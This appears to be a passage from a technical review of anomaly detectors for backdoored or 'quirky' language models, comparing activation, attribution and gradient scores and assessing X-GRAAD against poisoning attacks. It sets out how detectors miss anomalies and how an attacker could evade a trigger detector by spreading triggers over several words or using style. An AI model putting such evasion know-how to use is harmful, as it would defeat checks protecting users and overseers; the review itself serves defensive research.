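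Johnston and colleagues instead average the two differences, which can hide a failure. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to Alice's label on Alice's prompts, but only 40% to Bob's label on Bob's prompts. The differences in loss are 2.20 and −0.41, and their average of 0.90 looks like strong quirkiness, although the model does not follow Bob's rule.

By the stricter measure, Llama failed on SciQ, NLI and hemispheres. This is enough to explain its near-chance results on these datasets, such as 0.532 for activations and 0.536 for effects on NLI. The advantage that effects had on NLI comes from a single fine-tuned Mistral model, and Llama's near-chance results provide no independent check of it.

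Partial learning lowers the scores too. On the datasets other than arithmetic, Llama was less confident than Mistral, and it gave Alice's labels more weight on Bob's prompts than it gave Bob's labels on Alice's. It may therefore have answered some of Bob's prompts by its normal process. If it did so for a share $w$ of the prompts labelled anomalous, a perfect detector of mechanisms would have an AUROC of only $1 - w/2$, or 0.8 when $w = 0.4$, because it would rank that share no higher than normal inputs.

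Quirkiness and detection were significantly correlated on Llama, but less so on Mistral, and there were clear exceptions. Llama learned the faulty rule for population, yet no detector scored above 0.581 on that task with all layers combined. Sentiment also had high quirkiness and poor detection. Modular addition on Mistral had low quirkiness but perfect detection from activations.

That last exception makes the 1.000 ambiguous, because the AUROC counts every Bob-like prompt as an anomaly, whatever process the model used. If Mistral did modular addition the same way for every name, $w$ is 1 and a perfect detector of mechanisms should score 0.5. The activation-based detector would then be raising false alarms, probably because the activations encode which group a name belongs to, and the 0.815 for effects would be closer to the correct score. Alternatively, Mistral may have applied a different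 rule to Bob-like names, but too inaccurately to match the labels. In that case, both detectors found a real difference, and the activation-based detector separated the prompts better. Quirkiness cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the model's answers.

Missing anomalies clearly explain Llama's results on three datasets, but they can't explain the reversals on Mistral, because activations and effects came from the same model on the same prompts.

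The success of activation-based detection is much easier to predict from how far apart the two groups of prompts lie inside the model. At each layer, EleutherAI measured

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the groups' mean activations divided by the total variance. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose with $S$ in a clear S-shaped curve. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well with $S$ below 0.01, and few that did badly with $S$ above 0.1, apart from those on SciQ.

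This partly restates the result, since a detector that measures distance should do better when the groups are further apart. The weak relation between $S$ and how differently the model answered is more informative. In EleutherAI's update, the same measure computed on the output logits had an $R^2$ of only 0.09 with $S$. A model can therefore follow two clearly different rules while its activations for the two groups stay close together.

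### Following the answer instead of the mechanism

The effects are measured on the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, so their signs can depend on the answer. In the earlier two-head illustration, trusted effects averaged (1.0, 0.2), with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, and the anomalous input had effects of (0.1, 0.9). Suppose that nearly all the trusted answers are "Yes", and that the model uses the same heads in the same proportions to reach a "No". A normal "No" input then has effects of (−1.0, −0.2), which are 10 and 4 standard deviations from the mean. Its distance is $\sqrt{116} \approx 10.8$, which is greater than the anomalous input's distance of 8.3.

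The detector ranks the two inputs incorrectly when the abnormal process produces a "Yes". If the abnormal process also produces a "No", its effects become (−0.1, −0.9), with a distance of 12.3, and the ranking is correct.

A balanced trusted set would solve the problem in this example. If half the trusted effects are near (1.0, 0.2) and half near (−1.0, −0.2), the covariance matrix reflects that the two effects change sign together. The normal "No" then has a distance of 1.0 and the anomalous "Yes" has a distance of 8.2. Measuring the logit of the chosen answer minus that of the other answer would also solve it, because a normal "No" would then give the same effects as a normal "Yes".

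SciQ has almost exactly this imbalance. Johnston and colleagues report that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. When the faulty rule disagrees with the correct one on a hard question, the anomalous answer is therefore usually "true", like nearly all the trusted answers. The researchers kept this dataset to see how well detectors work when the data changes, although the change was much larger than they had intended.

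The separate AUROCs for questions on which the two rules agree and disagree help to show whether a score follows the answer. Consider a score that depends only on the answer and is higher for whichever answer is rarer in the trusted set. Where the rules agree, both groups of prompts get the same answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. Where they disagree, let $r$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is the more common one in the trusted set. A normal input gets the common answer with probability $r$, and an anomalous input gets the rare answer with probability $r$. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

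$$r^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2r(1-r) = r.$$

On SciQ, $r$ should be close to zero. The table gives EleutherAI's results for Mistral, again using the Mahalanobis distance with all layers combined.

| Dataset | Activations: all | Rules agree | Rules disagree | Effects: all | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.975 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
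| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.519 | 0.419 | 0.548 | 0.427 | 0.348 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.971 |

On SciQ, mean-ablation effects did somewhat worse where the rules disagreed, as the argument predicts. The pattern was far stronger for other scores. One based on probe shift fell from 0.587 where the rules agreed to 0.079 where they disagreed. Activations can have the same problem, since the score for their distance along the top principal components fell from 0.496 to 0.195. Quantum entropy on activations, the best offline method on average, also seems to have followed the answer on SciQ, but in the opposite direction, rising from 0.539 where the rules agreed to 0.881 where they disagreed.

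The overall SciQ figures are also misleading because they come from comparing every anomalous input with every normal one, including pairs in which the rules agree on one question and disagree on the other. The overall AUROCs, 0.548 for effects and 0.595 for activations, are each higher than both of the corresponding separate figures, so these mixed pairs must have raised them. Neither feature set reliably detected the mechanism on SciQ, and the gap between 0.595 and 0.548 is weak evidence of which is better.

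The results on Sentiment fit the argument more closely. Effects scored 0.549, near chance, where the rules agreed and 0.240, far below chance, where they disagreed. Sentiment did not have an extreme shift in labels, but $r$ depends only on the questions where the rules disagree. If the faulty rule usually errs in one direction, most of those questions have the same correct answer, even when the labels are balanced overall.

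On NLI, effects scored 0.916 on examples where both rules give the same answer, so their advantage there does not come from differences in the model's answer. They could still reflect the group the name belongs to or the model's confidence, since a model can give the same answer to both characters with different logits.

Population is a counterexample. Its labels shifted from 100% "true" on easy questions to 0% on hard ones, so $r$ is zero and a score that followed the answer should have failed where the rules disagreed. But Effects scored 0.971 on those questions, higher than where the rules agreed. Evidently the difference between the two groups can outweigh the shift in answers. The results for SciQ and sentiment suggest that some scores followed the answer, but confirming this would require fitting the same detectors to a trusted set with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers.

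*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses gradients to attribute the difference between French and English logits to sparse-autoencoder features in backdoored models. It found that a late-layer feature can receive a high attribution because it helps produce the French output, even if intervening on it doesn't control the backdoor.

### Attention heads as the unit

EleutherAI built its effect vectors from attention heads, which may be the wrong components. The main evidence for this is the apparent switch between MLP layers 30 and 31. EleutherAI plotted the ten strongest connections for NLI, population and hemispheres.

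Head effects omit the MLP layers but still scored 0.908 on NLI and 0.927 on population, so that omission is probably not the main problem. They scored only 0.666 on hemispheres, but the local outlier factor raised that to 0.853, so the choice of scoring rule accounts for much of the weakness there.

Head effects can respond to a switch in a later MLP layer because a head's effect on the output passes through that layer. In the earlier gate example, changing the gate altered the effects of ablating the two answers, even though the detector didn't ablate the gate. However, a change inside the MLP layers could leave the head effects almost the same. Activation-based scores have an advantage there because the residual stream includes what the MLP layers write to it. Johnston and colleagues' tables don't include separate results for ablating MLP outputs, so adding MLP effects might have made detection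 work on a dataset like sentiment, but this is untested.

A more detailed list of components could also produce more false alarms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different patterns of connections imply different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which a model that sees A B C D, some more tokens and then A B C should predict D. They varied how often the tokens had appeared in the training data and used an automated search to find the connections that mattered, which produced 75 circuits.

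The circuits for rare tokens differed from those for common tokens and were larger. But connections found for one frequency band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal representations between bands without disrupting the computation. They concluded that different circuits do not by themselves show different mechanisms.

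To a detector, a normal question with unusual words could therefore appear to depend on a different set of connections. The comparison is imperfect because the search discards connections one at a time and may keep either of two equivalent ones. An effect vector includes every component, so it avoids that arbitrary choice, but redundancy can still distort the effects.

A control experiment by the same researchers is closer to a quirky model. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to use a memorised mapping when given another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit analysis correctly found two mechanisms. Component-level methods can therefore detect a change of rule when the rules use separate components. The control provides less evidence about rules that share components, which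 may be common, given the overlap Li and Subramani found between tasks.

### Attributions to learned features

Sparse autoencoder features are smaller units than attention heads, but EleutherAI did not test the effects of ablating these features. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use attributions to learned features, but for other tasks and usually with labelled examples.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result. The researchers looked for incorrect reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output using a small number of active features. For each step, they then built an attribution graph, which links input tokens, features and output logits according to their estimated influence. They trained a classifier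 to detect errors from summaries of these graphs, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.925 on arithmetic, 0.759 on Boolean logic and 0.702 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best alternatives had 0.765, 0.588 and 0.626 on the same tasks. Probes trained on activations did much worse, at 0.53 to 0.56. The classifier's inputs included the features' activations and the probability of the final output, so its lead is not due to attributions alone. Removing the inputs that describe the graph's shape reduced the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909.

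Two other findings from Zhao and colleagues are discouraging for anomaly detection. First, the signs of an error depended on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on Boolean logic. Second, when they plotted the graph summaries in two dimensions, incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider distribution of correct steps. A classifier trained with labels can learn where that group is, but a distance-based score fitted only to correct steps would tend to rate such errors as ordinary.

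*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also trains a classifier on attribution graphs and reports that correct answers tend to have deeper, more integrated graphs, while unfaithful answers have fragmented ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits of transcoder features at selected reasoning tokens and combines them into a graph for each sentence.

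A defender may struggle to use feature attributions without knowing the backdoor's output. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) selects features by their contribution to that output when it is known. For a defender who doesn't know the trigger or the target, it selects the features whose activations have shifted most from a reference. Effects on sparse features could still improve detection, but none of these experiments tested them on the quirky models or with trusted data alone. The gradient estimates may also be less accurate for sparse features because the autoencoder adds its own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang left that nonlinearity's contribution to the error for future work.

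### Scoring rules that miss visible differences

The best-supported explanation is that the scoring methods failed to use information in the features. On sentiment, Mistral's activations scored 0.687 with the Mahalanobis distance, 0.760 with the same distance along the top principal components, and 0.975 with quantum entropy. On NLI, the same three methods gave 0.568, 0.673 and 0.814. Quantum entropy scored about the same where the two rules gave the same answer, with 0.974 on sentiment and 0.818 on NLI. The activations therefore differed between the two groups on both datasets, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance largely missed the difference.

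Quantum entropy had access to the test batch, which contained many anomalies, so its results do not show that a detector with only trusted data could have done as well. The version limited to principal components used only trusted data. It scored higher on sentiment and NLI, but its score on hemispheres fell from 0.988 to 0.754.

The scoring rule mattered just as much for effects. On modular addition, mean-ablation effects scored 0.885 with the local outlier factor, 0.815 with the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.483 when the detector concatenated all layers before computing that distance. On sentiment in Llama, Johnston and colleagues report that effects scored higher than activations with the local outlier factor (0.659 versus 0.488) but lower with the Mahalanobis distance (0.322 versus 0.541).

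Combining layers can hide a signal too. On Llama's sentiment dataset, Mahalanobis distance on effects scored 0.809 at layer 31 alone but 0.322 with all layers combined. On Mistral's sentiment dataset, the local outlier factor on principal-component effects scored 0.817 at layer 25 and 0.552 with layers combined. Layer 25 also scored 0.755 where the rules agreed, so the score did not depend only on the answer. But the researchers chose both layers using the anomaly labels, which a practitioner would not have.

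Plots suggest that the scores missed available information. EleutherAI's UMAP plot of layer 16 activations for the population dataset separated normal inputs from anomalous ones, easy questions from hard ones, and true answers from false ones. In the plot of effects at layer 1, anomalous inputs formed two spikes. EleutherAI suggested that the spikes might reflect the sizes of Bob's errors but had not checked.

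The contrast between plots and scores is sharper for sentiment. Anomalous inputs formed strong clusters in a UMAP plot of probe shift at layer 4, but scores based on probe shift were mostly between 0.40 and 0.45 when layers were combined. Plots can also miss differences. For activations, neither UMAP nor principal components separated normal from anomalous inputs at layer 16, even though quantum entropy reached 0.975 over all layers.

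Anomalous inputs can be clearly separated from normal ones in a plot and still get low anomaly scores. Suppose that trusted inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, that hard normal inputs lie at −3, and that anomalous inputs lie at +2. A plot will show two separate groups, but the Mahalanobis distance is 3 for the hard normal inputs and 2 for the anomalous ones, so the AUROC is zero. UMAP can use the test inputs when it arranges the points, whereas an online score compares each input only with the trusted data.

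A score well below 0.5 is therefore a sign that the detector has information but is using it in the wrong direction. Reversing the effect-based score on sentiment where the rules disagree would turn 0.240 into 0.760, but a practitioner would need labelled anomalies to know that reversing it helps.

### Whether effects carry separate information

The correlations Johnston and colleagues reported look like evidence that effects detect different anomalies from activations. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of another activation-based score, and 0.99 with that of a detector that counts how many sparse-autoencoder features are active on a new input but never on the trusted set. Its correlation with the AUROC of an effect-based score was only 0.60.

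However, each data point in these correlations is a detector for one dataset at one layer, not a single input. The correlation of 0.60 shows that effects and activations often do well on different datasets or at different layers, but not whether they flag different inputs within a dataset. Two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.8 could miss the same anomalies or different ones.

Comparing results layer by layer also gives effects an advantage. The gradients used to estimate effects at layer 5 depend on all the later layers, while the activations at layer 5 do not. An anomaly that begins at layer 20 can therefore change the effects at layer 5 while the activations there remain normal. This could partly explain why Johnston and colleagues found more cases where only effects beat chance than cases where only activations did. The added information about later layers would not help a detector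 that already uses activations from every layer.

The failure of simple combinations is also weak evidence that effects and activations don't carry separate information. If they did, a good combination should do better than either alone, but the two methods that EleutherAI tried mostly reproduced the results of one or the other. The table shows the Mahalanobis results for Mistral with all layers combined.

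| Dataset | Activations | Effects | Features concatenated | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.599 | 0.549 |
| Hemispheres | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |

Concatenating the features mostly gave results close to those for activations alone, while averaging the scores mostly gave results closer to those for effects alone. So on NLI and sentiment, each method failed in roughly the same places as the feature set that dominated it.

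The potential gain may still be small. Choosing the better feature set for each of the nine shared datasets would raise the average from 0.871 for activations alone to 0.909, and the whole increase would come from NLI. A combination that works input by input could do better, but only if effects catch anomalies that activations miss within the same dataset. Researchers could test this by setting both detectors to the same false-alarm rate and counting the anomalies that only one of them flags.

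## Gradient size and token attribution as anomaly scores

Attribution patching multiplies each gradient by a change in activation. Some simpler detectors use only the gradient's size. Most of these come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike a model's training data, such as a photograph of a cat given to a classifier of handwritten digits.

### The last-layer gradient as a product

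The best-known of these detectors is GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It starts from the KL divergence between a uniform prediction, which gives each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, and the classifier's actual prediction $p$:

$$D = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c - \log C.$$

GradNorm is the size of the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients on familiar images, so a low GradNorm suggests an anomaly.

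The last layer computes each logit as $f_c = \sum_i W_{ic}h_i + b_c$, where $h$ is the list of activations it receives. The derivative of $D$ with respect to $f_c$ is $p_c - 1/C$, and the derivative of $f_c$ with respect to $W_{ic}$ is $h_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial W_{ic}} = h_i\left(p_c - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

Adding up the absolute values of all these entries gives a product of two sums:

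$$\lVert\nabla_W D\rVert_1 = \underbrace{\sum_i |h_i|}_{U}\ \cdot\ \underbrace{\sum_c \left|p_c - \frac{1}{C}\right|}_{V}.$$

$U$ is the total size of the last layer's input features, and $V$ measures the classifier's confidence. Suppose there are ten classes, $U$ is 50, and the classes other than the predicted one share the remaining probability equally. If the predicted class has probability 0.3, $V$ is 0.4 and the score is 20. At 0.9 the score is 80, and at 0.99 it is 89.

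Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a classifier trained on ImageNet, using four sets of images from other categories as anomalies. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the best score based on the output and 0.620 for the Mahalanobis distance on features. Multiplying $U$ and $V$ helped, since the average was 0.747 with $U$ alone and 0.817 with $V$ alone.

GradNorm carries little information about mechanism. Both of its factors come from an ordinary forward pass, and $p$ is a function of $h$, so GradNorm is in effect an activation-based score. It also discards most of what $h$ contains. Two inputs that activate entirely different features get the same score if the features have the same total size and the classifier is equally confident on both.

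A backdoored input could even look more normal than a clean one. If a checkerboard trigger makes the classifier 99% sure of "airplane" and a real airplane makes it 90% sure, the picture with the trigger has the higher GradNorm unless its features are smaller. This is a prediction from the formula, because Huang and colleagues tested unfamiliar images, not backdoors.

In earlier layers, by contrast, the gradient's size could reflect a change in later processing. For a layer that multiplies a single activation vector $a$ by a weight matrix, it equals the size of $a$ times the size of the gradient with respect to the layer's output, and the second factor depends on everything the network does afterwards. But using more layers made detection of unfamiliar images worse. The AUROC was 0.811 with the gradients of all parameters and 0.764 with those of the first block of layers.

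### The critique of gradient norms

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argued that GradNorm's success has little to do with gradients. They first noted that researchers had given conflicting reasons for such scores. Lee and AlRegib, who had earlier used nearly the same gradient, expected it to be larger on unfamiliar inputs because a network would have to change more to learn them. Huang and colleagues expected it to be smaller on those inputs.

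Igoe and colleagues then compared gradient scores with scores that need no gradient. They trained on one of three small image datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and treated another as anomalous, which gives six pairs. GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.906. Its confidence factor $V$ alone averaged 0.935, the highest of the sixteen scores tested, and outperformed GradNorm on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where GradNorm scored 0.995 and $V$ scored 0.948.

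They also built a new gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over labels drawn from the model's own prediction. For the last layer it factorises too:

$$2\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_c p_c(1-p_c).$$

ExGrad averaged 0.925 on the small datasets, compared with 0.933 for its output factor alone. ExGrad's score fell to 0.694 on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues could not explain the fall, but part of the reason may be that ExGrad's two factors move the anomaly score in opposite directions. Familiar images tend to have larger features, which raise the anomaly score, and more confident predictions, which lower it.

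On ImageNet, confidence alone ($V$) had an AUROC of 0.816, lower than GradNorm's 0.864. Igoe and colleagues therefore multiplied the feature size by the energy score, $\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$, instead of by $V$. This product had an average AUROC of 0.879 and did better than GradNorm on all four sets of anomalies, and it requires no gradient.

In their last experiment, Igoe and colleagues tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that gradients detect a need for new features. A network can fit a uniform prediction at a single point without learning any features, so they added one training example from each class to the loss, which should make feature learning necessary. If the explanation is right, gradients of the whole network should then work better than those of the last layer, but the average AUROC was 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer.

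The average overstates this result because the gap comes entirely from the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where the whole-network score was at chance on both pairs. On the other four pairs, both versions averaged 0.928. The experiment provides no evidence that gradients from earlier layers help, and only weak evidence that they generally do harm.

Igoe and colleagues claimed only that whatever existing methods used from gradients was easier to get in other ways. The algebra proves this for the last layer. The experiments extend the claim to the size of other gradients but did not test detectors that use a gradient's direction.

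### Gradient scores since the critique

The meaning of a large gradient depends on the loss, the label and the parameters. If GradNorm used the predicted class $\hat{y}$ as its target instead of a uniform prediction, its value would be $2(1-p_{\hat{y}})\lVert h\rVert_1$, which falls as confidence rises. Huang and colleagues found that this version was smaller on familiar images and separated them poorly from unfamiliar ones. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) reports a pattern opposite to GradNorm's in CLIP, an image-text model, with trainable prompts. Similarly, *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites work in which unfamiliar inputs had larger and more erratic gradients. A defender who doesn't know which way the score moves could flag the most normal inputs.

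GradNorm has also fared poorly against newer scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on image classifiers trained on four datasets. In each setting, they identified a top group of scores that were statistically tied for best. On vision transformers, GradNorm reached the top group in only one setting, where the training data was TinyImageNet and the test images were very unlike it. Projecting the features onto the main directions of variation for the predicted class put GradNorm in the top group in four settings. This improvement is consistent with Igoe and colleagues' view that GradNorm depends on the features and the output, since the projection changes only the features.

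Direction is the more promising property. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, rely on the observation that a trained classifier's gradients tend to point in similar directions for inputs of the same class. They compute the average gradient $g^k$ of each class and the overall average $\bar g$, then find the principal components of the class averages. For a new input with gradient $g$, the score is

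$$s = \frac{\lVert P(g-\bar g)\rVert}{\lVert g-\bar g\rVert},$$

where $P$ projects onto those components. A value near 1 means that the gradient deviates from the average in a familiar direction, and a value near 0 means that it deviates in a new one. Doubling the deviation leaves the score unchanged.

Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients should be harder to imitate than activations, because gradients have many more dimensions and the familiar directions occupy only a few of them. On one CIFAR-100 classifier with pretrained features, GradPCA had an average AUROC of 0.940, and two other methods that project gradients had 0.929 and 0.879. The best detector on that classifier, with 0.954, applied a form of principal component analysis to activations, so methods using gradient direction were competitive with those using activations but not clearly better.

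GradPCA's main advantage was consistency. It had the highest average performance across six benchmarks, while other detectors often succeeded on one model and failed on another. For example, ReAct, which looks for unusual activation patterns, had an AUROC of 0.813 on the pretrained CIFAR-100 classifier and 0.210 on one trained from scratch. However, all these anomalies were unfamiliar images rather than unusual processes.

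### Attention and gradients for each token

Gradients can also show which part of an input matters. Das and colleagues (ICLR 2026) combine gradients with attention in a defence called X-GRAAD. They assume that when a text contains a trigger, the trigger token dominates both signals. Earlier work had found that attention concentrates on the trigger in backdoored versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text.

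The attention part averages the weight that token $j$ places on token $k$ over every head and layer, giving $\bar a_{jk}$. The total attention token $k$ receives is $A_k = \sum_j \bar a_{jk}$. The weights each token places sum to 1, so the mean of $A_k$ is always 1.

For the gradient part, let $\ell$ be the logit of the predicted class and $e_k$ the embedding of token $k$, the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input. The gradient importance is $G_k = \lVert\partial\ell/\partial e_k\rVert_2$, with mean $\bar G$. The score for the whole text is the highest token score:

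$$\psi(x) = \max_k\ (A_k - 1)\,\frac{G_k}{\bar G}.$$

A token with five times the average attention and five times the average gradient scores $4 \times 5 = 20$. A token with below-average attention has a negative score however large its gradient, so a trigger has to stand out in both attention and gradient. Unlike GradNorm, the score depends on where in the input the gradient is large, but it ignores the gradient's direction.

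If $\psi$ exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens, then classifies the altered text. Changing "cf" usually disables it as a trigger, while misspelling an ordinary word rarely changes the answer. The defender needs access to the model's attention weights and gradients.

### Results on planted trigger words

Das and colleagues tested three classifiers, built on BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, using short film reviews (SST-2), longer ones (IMDb) and news stories (AG's News). Three attacks planted the triggers, which were rare words like "cf". BadNets adds mislabelled examples to the training data. RIPPLES also shapes how the model represents poisoned and clean text, and LWS learns which words to substitute.

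They compared X-GRAAD with five defences: ONION, which removes words that a language model finds improbable in context; RAP, which perturbs the input; fine-tuning on clean data; MEFT, a modified form of fine-tuning; and PURE, which prunes suspicious attention heads and then fine-tunes. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered texts that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The table averages the published rates over the three attacks and three datasets, and includes a later test on RoBERTa.

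| Model | ONION | PURE | X-GRAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| ALBERT | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate above 0.8 in every BERT test on the two review datasets. With RAP, the rate ranged from 0.002 to 1. X-GRAAD usually reduced clean accuracy only slightly. It took 44 to 50 seconds on SST-2, while fine-tuning took over 1,000. In a test on AG's News, the combined score stopped more attacks than attention or gradients alone.

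These figures measure detection only indirectly, and the paper gives no AUROC to compare with other detectors. A trigger that the method misses stays in the text and should usually work, so a low attack success rate implies that few triggers were missed. The BERT threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 5% of clean texts should raise a false alarm. Together, these two rates suggest that the method detects rare trigger words very well.

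The zeros for BERT should be read with some caution. The model's clean accuracy on SST-2 is about 92%, so it should label some positive reviews negative even without a trigger. A rate of exactly zero is surprising unless the calculation leaves out ordinary errors or nearly all the errors are negative reviews labeled positive.

False alarms are a greater concern for ALBERT. Its scores were lower and less spread out, so Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 65th percentile, which should flag about 35% of clean texts. This rate is workable for X-GRAAD because it still classifies each flagged text after changing a few characters, but it would be too high for a monitor that sent flagged texts to a person. ALBERT also had the worst result in the main tests. The LWS attack on SST-2 succeeded 20% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 82%.

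X-GRAAD's results were weaker on DeBERTa. On the two review datasets, the average attack success rate was 0.17 under X-GRAAD, slightly worse than the 0.15 under ONION. On AG's News, BadNets succeeded 48.5% of the time under X-GRAAD, compared with 3.9% under ONION. Das and colleagues acknowledge some degradation on AG's News for RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The assumption that a trigger dominates both signals therefore holds better in some models than in others, even when the trigger is a single rare word.

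### Triggers spread over several words

Das and colleagues restrict their threat model to short, rare trigger words that work in any text, arguing that a reader could easily notice longer triggers. This excludes some attacks they mention, such as those triggered by a sentence structure or writing style.

The formula shows how quickly spreading out a trigger could weaken the score. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and the trigger as a whole receives a quarter of the attention and a quarter of the total gradient size. If it is split evenly over $m$ tokens, each has $5/m$ times the average of both, and scores

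$$\left(\frac{5}{m}-1\right)\frac{5}{m}.$$

A trigger that is a single token scores 20, while the tokens of a two-token trigger score 3.75 each and those of a three-token trigger score 1.11 each. With five tokens, the score is zero, the same as for a text in which every token matters equally. An ordinary word with 1.8 times the average attention and gradient scores 1.44, so it would outrank a trigger spread over three tokens.

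Das and colleagues planted three phrases as triggers in BERT and found that the model came to depend mainly on one word of each phrase rather than evenly on all of its words.

| Trigger phrase | Highest token score in one example | Attack success, undefended | With X-GRAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the silver quill" | 22.73 (part of "quill") | 1.00 | 0.012 |
| "a crimson echo" | 7.71 ("crimson") | 1.00 | 0.058 |
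| "james bond" | 33.01 ("bond") | 0.83 | 0.022 |

This extends the method to short phrases, at least when the attacker does nothing to stop the model from relying on a single word. In ordinary poisoning, one distinctive word may be enough to identify the phrase, so the model doesn't need to learn the rest. An attacker could add training examples that contain only part of the phrase and have normal labels, which should force the model to use several words. If the trigger is a style or sentence structure, there may be no single word that identifies it. Das and colleagues did not test either case, so the calculation remains the best guide to what would happen.

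Some evidence suggests that triggers also affect attention in other language models. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists a "double triangle" attention pattern, which appears when a prompt contains a trigger, as one of three signs of a backdoor. However, X-GRAAD needs a single token to receive far more attention than the others on average over all heads, which is a stronger condition than a distinctive pattern.

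### Anomalies in how the model computes an answer

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced quirky models, which are a harder test because the anomaly is in the rule the model applies. A token score may miss this anomaly. A name selects the rule, but every prompt contains a name, and the model may depend on "Alice" as much as on "Bob". If names also receive most of the attribution in the trusted prompts, X-GRAAD's threshold will be high and it will not flag Bob's prompts.

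When the correct rule and the faulty one agree, the name may have no effect on the answer at all. In the earlier gate example, the output is $gA + (1-g)B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two rules' answers and the name sets the gate $g$. The gradient with respect to the gate is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial g} = A - B,$$

which is zero when the answers are equal. If the name affects the output only through the gate, its gradient is zero as well, and the token score cannot pick it out. Zero ablation does not have this problem in that example.

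The gradient can vanish even when the rules disagree, if the gate has a sharp threshold as in the earlier example. Real models are unlikely to have exactly equal answers or flat gates, so some gradient would probably remain. Nobody appears to have tested X-GRAAD on quirky models to find out how much gradient remains.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* looks for backdoors inside the model instead. It trains a probe to find backdoor features in the model's representations, then attributes the backdoor to particular attention heads. This could locate a backdoor that can't be detected from any single token. But the researchers use the method to study backdoors they already know about, so it does not suit a defender who has only trusted data.

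### Unfamiliar inputs, dominant tokens and unusual processes

Four texts given to the same backdoored sentiment classifier show how these scores differ in what they detect. The last two columns are predictions from the formulas, and the GradNorm column is based on the assumption that GradNorm behaves the same way on text as on images.

| Text | Unusual process? | GradNorm | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
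| A recipe, which gets an uncertain prediction | Not necessarily | Flags it | Probably not |
| A short review whose verdict rests on the word "superb" | No | Does not flag it | May flag it |
| A review with the trigger "cf" and a confident prediction | Yes | Does not flag it | Flags it |
| A review whose writing style is the trigger, with a confident prediction | Yes | Does not flag it | Probably not |

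The recipe is an unfamiliar input, but the classifier may process it using the same word-by-word evidence it uses for reviews. The word "superb" is a legitimate dominant token because the review's sentiment depends on it. X-GRAAD cannot learn from trusted examples that "superb" is a normal reason for a positive label and "cf" is not. It relies on triggers dominating more strongly than ordinary words, as the rare words in Das and colleagues' tests usually did.

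Flagging a text when either score is high would catch "cf", but it would produce the false alarms of both scores and still miss the style-based trigger. Catching that trigger requires comparing the reasons behind a prediction with those behind trusted predictions, as Keenan and colleagues do.

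## Comparing how losses respond to parameter changes

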